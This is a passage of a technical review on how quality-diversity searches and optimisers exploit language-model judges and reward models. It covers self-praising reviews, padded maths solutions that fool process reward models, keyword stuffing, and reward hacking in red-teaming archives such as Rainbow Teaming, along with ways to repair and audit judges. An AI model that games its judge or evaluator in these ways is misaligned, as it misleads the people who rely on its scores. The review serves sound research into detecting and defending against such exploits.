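*Quality Diversity through AI Feedback*, an early report on the method from Aleph Alpha in May 2023, gives an example from a search for reviews of the film *Die Hard*. Reviews were scored by their similarity to the phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'", and a separate language model measured their sentiment. After 500 iterations, the elite in cell 19 of 20, near the positive end, read in full: "This is review for the movie Die Hard." The sentiment model had classified this sentence as a positive review.

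In a larger search with 400 cells, Aleph Alpha reported a QD score of 136 for the archive and 42 for a search that optimised only the quality score. A sentence like that one would have counted towards the QD score as a high-quality review.

Bradley and colleagues later compared the two kinds of judge on opinions about vegetables. The table gives readers' average ratings for five texts from one run of each version.

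| How the search varied texts | Starting examples | Embedding judge | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing all examples in the prompt | No | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Replacing all examples in the prompt | Yes | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Replacing one example at a time | No | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Replacing one example at a time | Yes | 2.3 | 3.7 |

The language-model judge led to better texts in all four cases. The embeddings supplied both the cells and the scores, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

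The embedding judge's query was "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". In all four runs, the elite in the neutral cell was a close copy of it, such as "Random opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods." Both readers gave each copy a 1. The elites at the most positive end averaged 2.75, and the best of them, "Eating more vegetables and plant-based foods is fantastic," got a 4.

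The diversity measure explains this pattern. A copy of the query expresses no opinion, so it fits the neutral cell. A text must praise vegetables to reach the positive end, and the added praise makes it less like the query and lowers its score. The exploit therefore became less effective when it changed cells, as in Rocks and Diamonds, and real opinions had a better chance outside the neutral cell.

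### GPT-4 as writer and judge

Bradley and colleagues also tried a stronger model, GPT-4, which wrote poems, rated them from 1 to 10 and sorted them into 25 cells, one for each combination of five genres and five tones. QDAIF's QD score was 130 after 200 iterations, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance and 99 for repeatedly rewriting one starting poem.

GPT-4's ratings of the same poem varied by no more than a point. This rules out large random errors, but the comparison had no human ratings to check for systematic ones. A simpler method that asked GPT-4 for a random genre and tone each time matched the best version of QDAIF, so much of the gain may have come from asking for variety.

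In this search, a new poem that tied with the elite in its cell had a 50 per cent chance of replacing it. This rule would make some exploits less permanent, because a poem that deserved its 10 could replace an exploit rated 10, which is impossible when a replacement must score higher.

Using one model as both writer and judge risks biased scores. In *LLM Review* (2026), language models improve stories by commenting on one another's drafts. The judge gave the highest scores when GPT-4o was the writer, but those stories scored lower on a rule-based measure of novelty. *LLM Review* suggests that the judge may have favoured writing from its own model family. The judge's scores also rose with the size of the writing model, while rule-based novelty stayed about the same. The paper takes this as a sign that larger models write better without being more original.

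### How reliable current judges are

The 2023 results show how a search can exploit a judge, but the models are now several generations old, so we can't infer from them how often exploitation happens today. More recent studies mostly test the judge without running a search to raise its scores.

*LitBench* (2025) measured how often language models and human readers preferred the same story in a pair. Random guessing would match readers 50 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with them 73.1 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 70.2 per cent and the small Llama 3.1 8B 58.1 per cent.

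A rough calculation shows what this would mean for an archive. If scores and quality have a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

An accuracy of 73.1 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.66, and 58.1 per cent to about 0.25. The text ranked best of 100 in a cell would then have an expected quality 1.66 standard deviations above average with the better judge and 0.63 with the worse one, compared with 2.51 for a perfect judge. These figures assume that readers' choices reflect true quality, which probably makes the judges look worse than they are, because readers disagree among themselves. They also assume that the search finds no exploits, which makes the archive look better.

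Rewriting the judge's instructions seems to help only a little. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested how well a language model applying written criteria predicted upvotes for creative writing. With Gemma-4-31B as the judge, optimising the instructions raised the AUC, the chance of ranking a successful piece above an unsuccessful one, from 0.640 to 0.652. The best combination of judge and instructions still scored 0.14 below the paper's full model, which suggests that much of what readers like is hard to put into a grading instruction.

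The wording of the question can matter more. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested models at different stages of their training as judges of pairs of stories. Every judge passed a basic competence check when asked which story was better. When asked which was more creative, every post-trained judge failed the check, although the base models passed. Some judges stopped discriminating between scrambled texts and chose whichever came in a particular position. A search that used such a judge to assess creativity could fill its archive with texts that aren't stories, as QDAIF did when it started without examples.

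The same study found, more reassuringly, that post-training hardly changed judges' preference for text they can easily predict. Other researchers had reported this preference, which would work against original writing. When judges were asked which story was better, no judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as a percentage point.

The strength of the judge also matters. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used language models to learn grading criteria from examples of expert human writing, then compared how four judges scored texts by experts and by a current model, Muse Spark 1.1. The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, ranked the model's stories and Wikipedia articles above the experts'. The other three ranked the experts' higher, and all four did so for sections of research papers.

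A search that uses a judge like Qwen3.5-27B could raise its scores while moving away from expert writing. A typical model-written story would replace an expert story in its cell, and re-testing would not restore the expert story.

### Recent searches that use these judges

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (September 2026) contains the clearest record in recent work of a search exploiting a language-model judge. Its author, Vansh Wahi, ran systems that repeatedly rewrote prompts for reviewing contracts and computer code. Each search improved a single prompt and kept no archive.

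With the keyword-filled preamble, the judge accepted 80.0 per cent of rationales, up from 23.1 per cent, but the system became no more precise at finding defects in contracts. The optimiser had no information about which keywords the judge favoured. It found them because using them was easier than improving the reasoning.

Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality judge whose agreement with the reference scores was 80 per cent on its tuning set but only 51.9 per cent on the full set. Four rounds of rewriting the rubric never raised agreement above its initial 46.3 per cent. Making the judge write its reasons before its score instead of afterwards raised it to 51.9 per cent.

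The lower figure on the full set probably reflects overfitting to the small tuning set, but the labels complicate the comparison. People scored only the 15 directories used for tuning. A model that Wahi had tuned to match those scores labelled the other 39, so the 51.9 per cent figure mostly measures agreement between two models. The evidence also comes from a single model family, and mostly from single runs. It covers contracts and code, where a reviewer can often point to a definite mistake, and definite mistakes are harder to identify in a story.

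A second language model reviewed the proposed changes by reading them, but it could not tell what they would do. Wahi's automatic checks intervened 13 times, six of them on changes that the reviewer had approved but that made results worse. One of these changes reduced a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

Guo and colleagues' method is the closest recent counterpart to QDAIF, which they used as one of their comparison methods. Their archive has 512 cells for creative writing, and GPT-4 scores each text for coherence (40 per cent of the total), fluency (30 per cent) and relevance (30 per cent). They checked these scores against 300 human annotations and found a rank correlation of 0.84.

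This agreement is much better than the *LitBench* results suggest, perhaps because it is easier to judge coherence and relevance than to judge which story people prefer. A dull story can score full marks on all three criteria.

A correlation of 0.84 is also less reassuring for an archive than it seems, because an archive keeps only the highest scorers. If scores and human ratings had a joint normal distribution with this correlation, the correlation among the top 1 per cent of scores would be only about 0.43, even without any exploits. To find out whether the search is exploiting GPT-4, people would need to rate many of the final elites and compare them with texts that scored slightly lower.

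*Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) splits a vague task into separate requirements, which should make the judge's scores more consistent from one evaluation to the next. It may also make some exploits harder, since a spy story containing only praise for itself would fail a requirement to describe what the spy does. But the search can still exploit any requirement that the judge misreads in the same way each time.

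Language models that measure novelty raise a related problem. *QD-Rec* (2026) evolves recommendations and uses a language model to decide whether each new one differs enough from its nearest neighbours in the archive. In eight test scenarios, the archive kept growing, but its diversity, measured by average distance between embeddings, barely changed after about 100 evaluations. According to the paper, new entries probably fill gaps in the region the archive already covers. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how much variety the search has added.

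### Learning the diversity measure from people

Instead of asking a language model what counts as different, a search can learn this from people. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* shows an evaluator three solutions and asks which of two is more similar to the third. A small model then learns to place solutions on a map where similar ones are close together. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the positions of three solutions and the evaluator said that the first is more like the second than the third, training reduces

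$$\max\bigl(0,\; m + D(z_1, z_2) - D(z_1, z_3)\bigr),$$

where $D$ is distance and $m$ is a margin. The loss is zero once the third solution is further away than the second by at least $m$. The map supplies the cells for MAP-Elites. As the search finds better solutions, the method collects more judgements, updates the map and sorts the current solutions again.

In a test with a simulated robot arm, the method scored nearly as well as a search that used the arm's true end position as its diversity measure. Across all the solutions found during the search, the method had a QD score of 72.5 out of 100, compared with 74.8 for the true measure and 53.0 for the best method that learned a measure without feedback. In the final archive alone, the method scored 56.4 and the true measure 74.8, so the learned map had discarded some useful variety. The feedback in this test came from the known positions,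 not from people. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) independently developed a similar method and also found that learned measures matched people's requirements better than measures derived from the data alone.

The 2024 version of *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* adds a blind study in which 50 people compared the archive's pictures with the random pictures that CLIP scored highest. For simple prompts, people preferred the archive's pictures in 58.4 per cent of responses and the random ones in 31.9 per cent. For prompts that combined two objects, such as a brown car and a red clock, they judged the archive's pictures more accurate in 52.8 per cent of responses and the random ones in 40.6 per cent. The average CLIP scores were nearly equal for simple prompts, so they would not have shown how much people preferred the archive's pictures.

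This is useful evidence that variety can help when the judge is imperfect. However, the search can still exploit the quality score, because the picture with the highest CLIP score wins each cell. If that score is too high, human feedback about similarity does not correct it.

The diversity measure isn't fully protected from exploitation either. In the picture experiments, the similarity model DreamSim supplied the answers to the questions instead of people. The search could exploit errors in DreamSim, and the study's diversity scores wouldn't reveal them because they also came from DreamSim. The human ratings provide a separate check.

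For writing, a diversity measure learned from people's similarity judgments might limit how far some exploits spread. QDAIF's judge put four self-praising texts in different genre cells, but most people would probably find them similar. A map that placed them close together would give them fewer cells and leave more room for real stories. The measure would not help with exploits that look different to people, because the evaluators judge only how similar two texts are, not whether either is good.

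## Using an archive to find and repair a judge's faults

Someone testing a judge can use the search to look for exploits and sort them by kind, then train the judge to stop rewarding them.

### A stress test of process reward models

In August 2026, Shihab and Afrin ran such a test on process reward models, using school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Their search starts with correct solutions and edits them. An edit counts as an exploit if it makes the final answer wrong and raises the judge's score.

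The archive is a grid of 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five sizes. An edit can add a confident conclusion, add steps that appear to check the work, present the wrong result in formal mathematical language, change the final number, or repeat the wrong answer. Each cell keeps the edit that raised the score most. For each problem, the search tries one edit of each kind and then 40 variations on the edits kept in the cells.

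The main judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, gives each step a probability of being correct. The user combines these probabilities into one score by taking their mean or their minimum. Across 107 problems, the search found 44 exploits under mean scoring, in 10 of the 25 cells, but only one under minimum scoring. The largest gain was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most were much smaller. The search found an exploit for 16.8 per cent of the problems, and one with a gain above 0.1 for 3.7 per cent.

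### Why padding raises a mean but not a minimum

Most of the successful edits added steps that appeared to check the work. Suppose a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, a mean of 0.85. Changing the last step to a wrong answer lowers its score to 0.3 and the mean to 0.725. Six extra steps that score 0.99 each then raise the mean to 0.884, so the wrong solution outscores the right one.

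In general, if a solution has $k$ steps with mean score $\bar r$, adding $m$ steps with mean score $\bar u$ gives a new mean of

$$\frac{k\bar r + m\bar u}{k+m} = \bar r + \frac{m}{k+m}(\bar u - \bar r).$$

Padding therefore raises the mean whenever the added steps score above the existing average, but it can never raise the minimum, because the lowest-scoring step still counts. In the example, the minimum falls from 0.8 to 0.3 when the answer changes, regardless of padding.

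The padding doesn't have to be deceptive. When Shihab and Afrin used a different set of edits, all 47 exploits came from the two that added filler or restated the goal, and none from the three that corrupted the working without adding anything.

Minimum scoring can still be exploited in other ways. An edit can rewrite the lowest-scoring step, and the judge may give every step of a wrong solution a high score. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the search found 19 exploits under minimum scoring, compared with 41 under mean scoring, and the largest gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020.

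A process reward model from RLHFlow had exploits in all 25 cells, but none raised the score by more than 0.005. Exploit coverage makes this model look much worse than Qwen's, although its largest known fault is more than fifty times smaller. A third model appeared to have no exploits only because the software failed to read its scores and returned zero for everything.

### Whether the test needed MAP-Elites

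Shihab and Afrin also gave three other methods the same 45 evaluations per problem on the Qwen model.

| Search method | Share of cells with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Single-objective search | 0.12 |
| MAP-Elites | 0.40 |
| Random edits | 0.48 |
| Trying every cell in turn | 0.48 |

The single-objective search found exploits in only three cells, so looking in many places clearly helped. But random edits did this at least as well as MAP-Elites. In a second comparison, on about half the problems, random edits and MAP-Elites both reached 0.40 coverage, while retrying every cell reached 0.48 and single-objective search 0.18.

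With 45 evaluations and 25 cells, a tester can try every cell once with 20 evaluations to spare. MAP-Elites spends some of its evaluations returning to cells it has already visited, and in an earlier run it reached only about 18 cells per problem. Its ability to build on earlier finds might matter more in a grid with thousands of cells, or where exploits are hard to construct, but this experiment didn't test that.

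The ten exploited cells may also come from only a few separate faults. The cells must involve at least two kinds of edit, because each kind has only five sizes, but padding could explain most or all of them.

Other methods can find varied faults without an archive. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that another model would get wrong. Without a reward for varied wording, the questioner kept reusing a few templates, such as questions beginning "How many". A reward for varied meaning increased the number of skills in which it found failures from 108 to 118.

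### What coverage can guarantee

Shihab and Afrin prove that the worst remaining fault can be large even after a tester repairs the exploits in most cells. Suppose each of 100 cells contains a fault of size 1 and the tester repairs 99 of them perfectly. The average fault is then 0.01, but the worst is still 1.

They demonstrated this on an artificial grid of 576 cells whose faults they knew exactly. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and a simulated repair then reduced the fault to 0.017 in every cell the search had reached. The largest fault at the start was 1.

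| Cells repaired | Worst remaining fault |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.017 |

At 96 per cent coverage, the worst fault was about ten times the 0.06 expected if it had shrunk in proportion to the number of unrepaired cells. Raising coverage from 55 to 82 per cent did not reduce it, because the search had still missed the worst cell.

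Coverage does limit the average. Let $\rho$ be the share of cells repaired, $\varepsilon$ an upper limit on the faults left in them, $U$ the largest fault elsewhere before the repair, and $\zeta$ the most that retraining increases any fault elsewhere. Then

$$\text{average fault} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)(U+\zeta).$$

The term $\zeta$ is necessary because training a neural network on one kind of exploit can make it more vulnerable to another. The limit $\varepsilon$ is hard to establish. A search that finds nothing in a repaired cell may have missed an exploit, since two edits in the same cell can differ greatly in wording and meaning.

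A guarantee about the worst fault has to take account of how far each possible exploit is from one that the tester has checked. Shihab and Afrin assume that the size of a fault changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance. If every possible exploit lies within distance $r$ of a checked example, and no checked example has a fault larger than $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{worst fault} \le \varepsilon + L\,r.$$

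Checking more examples helps only if it reduces $r$. Twenty more examples of padding don't help with an exploit of a different kind. When Shihab and Afrin put figures from the Qwen archive into the formula, the limit was $0.02 + 0.46 \times 1 = 0.48$ whether they counted 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells as checked. It fell to 0.02 only when they counted all 25.

A limit of 0.48 offers little reassurance, since it is higher than the largest gain the search had found before any repair. Even the figure of 0.02 is not a guarantee, because $L$ is only the steepest change observed and the distance is measured between cells, not between solutions. For an essay grader, nobody knows how to define a distance that would include every possible exploit.

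### Repairing the judge

Shihab and Afrin then used the exploits to retrain the Qwen model. They searched for exploits on 53 problems and kept another 54 for testing. If $A$ is the set of exploits, each made by an edit $\tau$ to a correct solution $x$, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\lambda}{|A|}\sum_{(x,\tau)\in A}\max\bigl(0,\; S(\tau(x)) - S(x) + m\bigr).$$

The sum penalises the judge unless the correct solution outscores the edited one by at least the margin $m$. The first term keeps scores on ordinary solutions close to their original values, so that the judge cannot avoid the penalty by changing all its scores. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

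A new search then attacked the retrained judge on the 54 test problems. The repair was also repeated with exploits from random edits, from trying every cell, and from selecting only the strongest, to test whether the archive made a difference. Ranges in the table cover repeated training runs.

| Source of training examples | Share of problems with an exploit | Average gain | Ranking accuracy (AUROC) |
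|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.148 | 0.021 | 0.884 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 0.037–0.074 | 0.006–0.009 | 0.915–0.935 |
| Random edits | 0.037 | 0.004–0.005 | 0.937–0.938 |
| Every cell | 0.037 | 0.004–0.005 | 0.938–0.939 |
| Strongest exploits only | 0.037 | 0.005 | 0.941–0.949 |
| Ordinary solutions only | 0.148 | 0.021 | 0.884 |

The repair worked, but examples from the archive were no better than the others, even though the archive supplied 20 exploits and the other sources 13. The differences between sources are small, since 0.037 is two problems out of 54 and 0.074 is four. Training on ordinary solutions changed nothing, so the improvement came from the exploits and not from the extra training itself.

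This was a weak test of whether variety helps, because all 20 exploits in the archive used the same kind of edit. Shihab and Afrin had planned to leave one kind of edit out of the training and see whether the repair still protected against it, but every exploit used the kind they left out, so they had nothing to train on.

The repair also left some large faults. After the judge was trained on the archive, the biggest gain the fresh search found was between 0.177 and 0.212, compared with 0.333 before. The retrained judge ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones more reliably, but its scores became less accurate as probabilities because it gave higher scores to both.

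*RewardExplainer* (2026) repaired reward models without an archive. It generated explanations for a reward model's preferences in 50 pairs of answers, tested those explanations by changing the answers, and identified six likely faults, including preferences for needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Training on examples of these faults improved all three reward models on two tests of resistance to superficial cues and mostly preserved their general ability.

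### Archives of prompts that a judge scores

Most judges have no answer key to check them against. This is usually true in red-teaming, the search for inputs that make a model behave badly so that its developers can fix it. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied MAP-Elites to red-teaming. Its archive has 100 cells, one for each combination of ten harm categories and ten prompt styles, and a language model judges how unsafe the tested model's responses are. *T-MAP* (2026) uses a similar archive for agents that operate software tools.

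An archive entry can succeed because the tested model has a fault or because the judge has one. If the judge labels a harmless response harmful, the prompt that drew the response is an exploit, and developers who trust the archive will spend time on a problem their model doesn't have.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared two ways of deciding which prompt to keep in an archive cell. In their standard method, a judge, Llama 2 70B, picks the less safe of two responses. The alternative keeps whichever prompt gets the higher score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. Selecting by score produced a higher success rate according to Llama Guard but a lower one according to GPT-4, which had no part in the search. Samvelyan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking.

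Selecting by score also nearly stopped the search. Once entries reached the maximum score of 1, hardly anything could replace them, whereas selecting by comparison continued to update the archive. But the two versions used different judges, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from comparing responses instead of scoring them.

In a cybersecurity version, a different automatic judge counted all 100 archive entries as successes for each of four tested models. Human experts, who checked only one run per model, agreed with 94, 80, 92 and 80 per cent of these verdicts. If the experts' labels are correct, exploits of the judge held between 6 and 20 per cent of the cells.

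Successful prompts also spread between cells. Samvelyan and colleagues normally discard a new prompt if its wording is too close to its parent's, which removes about 24 per cent of candidates. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92 to 99 per cent, but the archive became much more repetitive as near-copies of effective prompts filled several cells. The filter would also slow the spread of an exploit, although it could block a useful prompt worded much like its parent.

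After Samvelyan and colleagues trained the tested model on 12 archives, the success rate of prompts from three other archives fell from 92 to 0.3 per cent, as judged by GPT-4. But when they ran a new search against the retrained model, the success rate reached 39 per cent. A repair tested only on old exploits can therefore look far more complete than it is. Samvelyan and colleagues did not compare the archives with an equally large set of prompts from another kind of search.

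### How judge error enters the archive

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) used as its judge a simple program that looked for phrases that signal a refusal. In a manual check of 50 responses, the judge had misclassified about 12 per cent. Most of these errors were evasive responses marked as refusals, and none was a refusal marked as a success.

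A missed success only leaves a cell emptier than it should be, but the sample is small, and an archive magnifies the opposite error, passing a failure, even when it is rare. If a judge wrongly passes 1 per cent of failures and a cell receives 50 failed candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 39 per cent. A random sample of responses therefore understates the error rate among elites, which the search selected because they passed.

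The definition of success can introduce a larger error than the judge's mistakes. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran MAP-Elites against four generations of Google's Gemma models. The paper's original version counted every non-refusal as a success. A corrected version in November 2026 also required the judge to label the response harmful.

| Tested model | Old success rate | Corrected success rate |
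|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 45.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 68.7% | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 33.9% | 12.3% |

The old measure overstated success by a factor of two to three, and overstated by a factor of 6 to 16 how often prompts found for one generation worked on another. The order of the models stayed the same, but in the copyright category of harm, the reported success rate fell from 100 per cent for every generation to between 16 and 34 per cent.

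The corrected rates still depend on an 8-billion-parameter judge. When a 70-billion-parameter model rechecked 46 high-scoring responses that the smaller judge had labelled harmful, it labelled 34 of them harmful too. The two models' refusal labels matched 96 per cent of the time, but their harm labels matched only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

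*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found similar problems on a larger scale. It compared safety judges with 6,442 human-verified labels on responses to adversarial prompts, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. Their errors especially inflated the apparent success of best-of-$n$ selection, which resembles how an archive picks its elites.

The judge's errors can also vary from cell to cell. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of a response could raise a judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful responses it missed, by up to 0.24. If the archive sorts prompts by style, and the responses take on that style, some rows of the grid may look safer than they are because the judge misses more of their harmful responses.

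A judge that also assigns the cells can make an archive look more varied than it is. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, used language models to score responses and to classify both the harm and the style of the prompt. When a model not used in the search reclassified the styles, the QD score fell by 2 to 10 per cent, depending on the tested model, because prompts that had held separate cells now competed for the same one. Their method still beat the two alternatives they rechecked. They did not recheck the harmfulness scores, so the comparison does not show how many entries exploited the judge that gave them.

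### Combining several judges

Averaging helps only with errors that the judges don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging helps for reward models from separate training runs, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) analyses how shared errors limit this benefit.

Shared errors are large in current language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. For $k$ judges whose errors have correlation $\bar\rho$, the equivalent number of independent judges is

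$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho},$$

which gives 2.18 for this panel. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth only 2.52. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. The calculation applies to correct votes as well as wrong ones, so even a unanimous verdict carries no more weight than 3.51 independent votes.

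In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 candidates, an elite chosen by one judge has an expected error of 1.77 and a true quality of 1.77. Nine independent judges would reduce the error to 0.26 and raise quality to 2.38, but nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 reduce the error only to 0.95 and raise quality to 2.08. Using the correlated judges is still a worthwhile improvement if the errors are normally distributed, but it gives no protection against an exploit that every judge overrates.

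Some exploits raise the scores of more than one judge. Every exploit that Shihab and Afrin found in the Qwen model also raised the RLHFlow model's score, and 93 per cent of those found in the RLHFlow model also raised Qwen's. The average of the two scores would therefore have risen for all of Qwen's exploits, although perhaps by less than Qwen's score alone. Searches for fooling images also succeeded against the average of three classifiers.

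*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same failure in training. A language model was trained on GSM8K problems using scores from several evaluators. The scores rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the scores continued to rise.

### Keeping a second judge out of the search

A judge that takes no part in the search can check its results, as GPT-4 did for the archives that Llama Guard had scored. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three such judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and relied on their unanimous verdicts, so an exploit had to fool all three. Each judge agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

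The second judge will have its own biases, so a gap between its scores and the first judge's is hard to interpret. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore looks only at how the gap changes, using both judges to grade new responses every 20 training steps. If one judge is consistently more lenient, the gap stays constant, so a widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the biases of the judge it is trained on.

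The same check would work for an archive if the tester followed the same cells over time. The whole archive's average would be misleading because it changes whenever the search fills new cells. The gap can also widen without exploitation, for example if the second judge penalizes long answers and the search finds good answers that happen to be long.

The opposite error is more dangerous. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, describes models trained against judges that reason before answering, whose outputs also fooled the stronger judge held back for checking. These outputs won 89.6 per cent of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. When two judges share a weakness, their scores rise together, so no gap appears between them to reveal the fault.

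A better judge inside the search can still help. The same review reports on models trained with medical grading criteria. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training under a weak judge, but showed no such trend under a strong one. Even with the strong judge, evaluators who did not use the criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent of prompts, because the criteria had left out something that mattered.

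### Asking people to check a sample

People who cannot check a whole archive can check a random sample of it. Suppose an archive has 100 elites, and someone examines 20 at random and finds four exploits. The best estimate is that 20 of the 100 are exploits, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 7 to 41. If the sample were not random, the checks would show only that the number lies between 4 and 84, because any of the 80 unexamined elites could be exploits.

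Dividing the archive into regions can make the estimate more precise and show where the exploits are. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this for a model's answers, which it groups by the model's stated confidence. People check a random sample from each group, and the overall accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat\theta_j,$$

where $\pi_j$ is group $j$'s share of all the answers and $\hat\theta_j$ the accuracy found in its sample. In an archive, the groups could be rows of the grid, such as all the horror stories or all the prompts in one style.

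The judge's scores can also reduce the number of human checks, provided that they do not replace them. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that a judge score everything and people rate a random part of it. In its simplest form, the estimate of average quality is

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in A}(h_i - s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the judge's score for elite $i$, $h_i$ the human rating, and $A$ the random sample of $n$ elites from the archive's $N$. If the judge's average is 9.2 out of 10 and people rate the sampled elites three points lower than the judge did, the corrected average is 6.2.

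This correction is valid however bad the judge is, because a random sample shows the judge's average error. A good judge only makes the estimate more precise. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a more elaborate method based on this principle with judges that were too generous, judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82, and judges that all failed on the same 8 per cent of cases. The estimates were valid in every test and needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

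The human ratings have to come from the archive itself. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that human-labelled examples are essential for correcting a judge's bias. However, error rates measured on ordinary examples do not apply to elites. On medical criteria, one weak judge in *Checking the Checkers* wrongly failed 6.8 per cent of items that met the standard. At that rate, a judge would pass only 93.2 per cent of an archive in which every entry was genuine. Yet the judge of the cybersecurity archives passed 100 per cent, including the entries that experts rejected, because the search had already discarded whatever the judge would fail.

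Checking a sample can show roughly how many elites are exploits without finding most of them. In the example with four exploits among 20 checked elites, about 16 more probably remain among the other 80. A sample can also miss rare faults. If an archive of 100 elites contains five exploits, a random check of 20 has a 32 per cent chance of missing all five.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of item where the judge's scores predict those ratings poorly. A small first sample of human ratings from each region of an archive would show where those items are, and most of the remaining ratings could then go to the regions where people and the judge disagreed most unpredictably.
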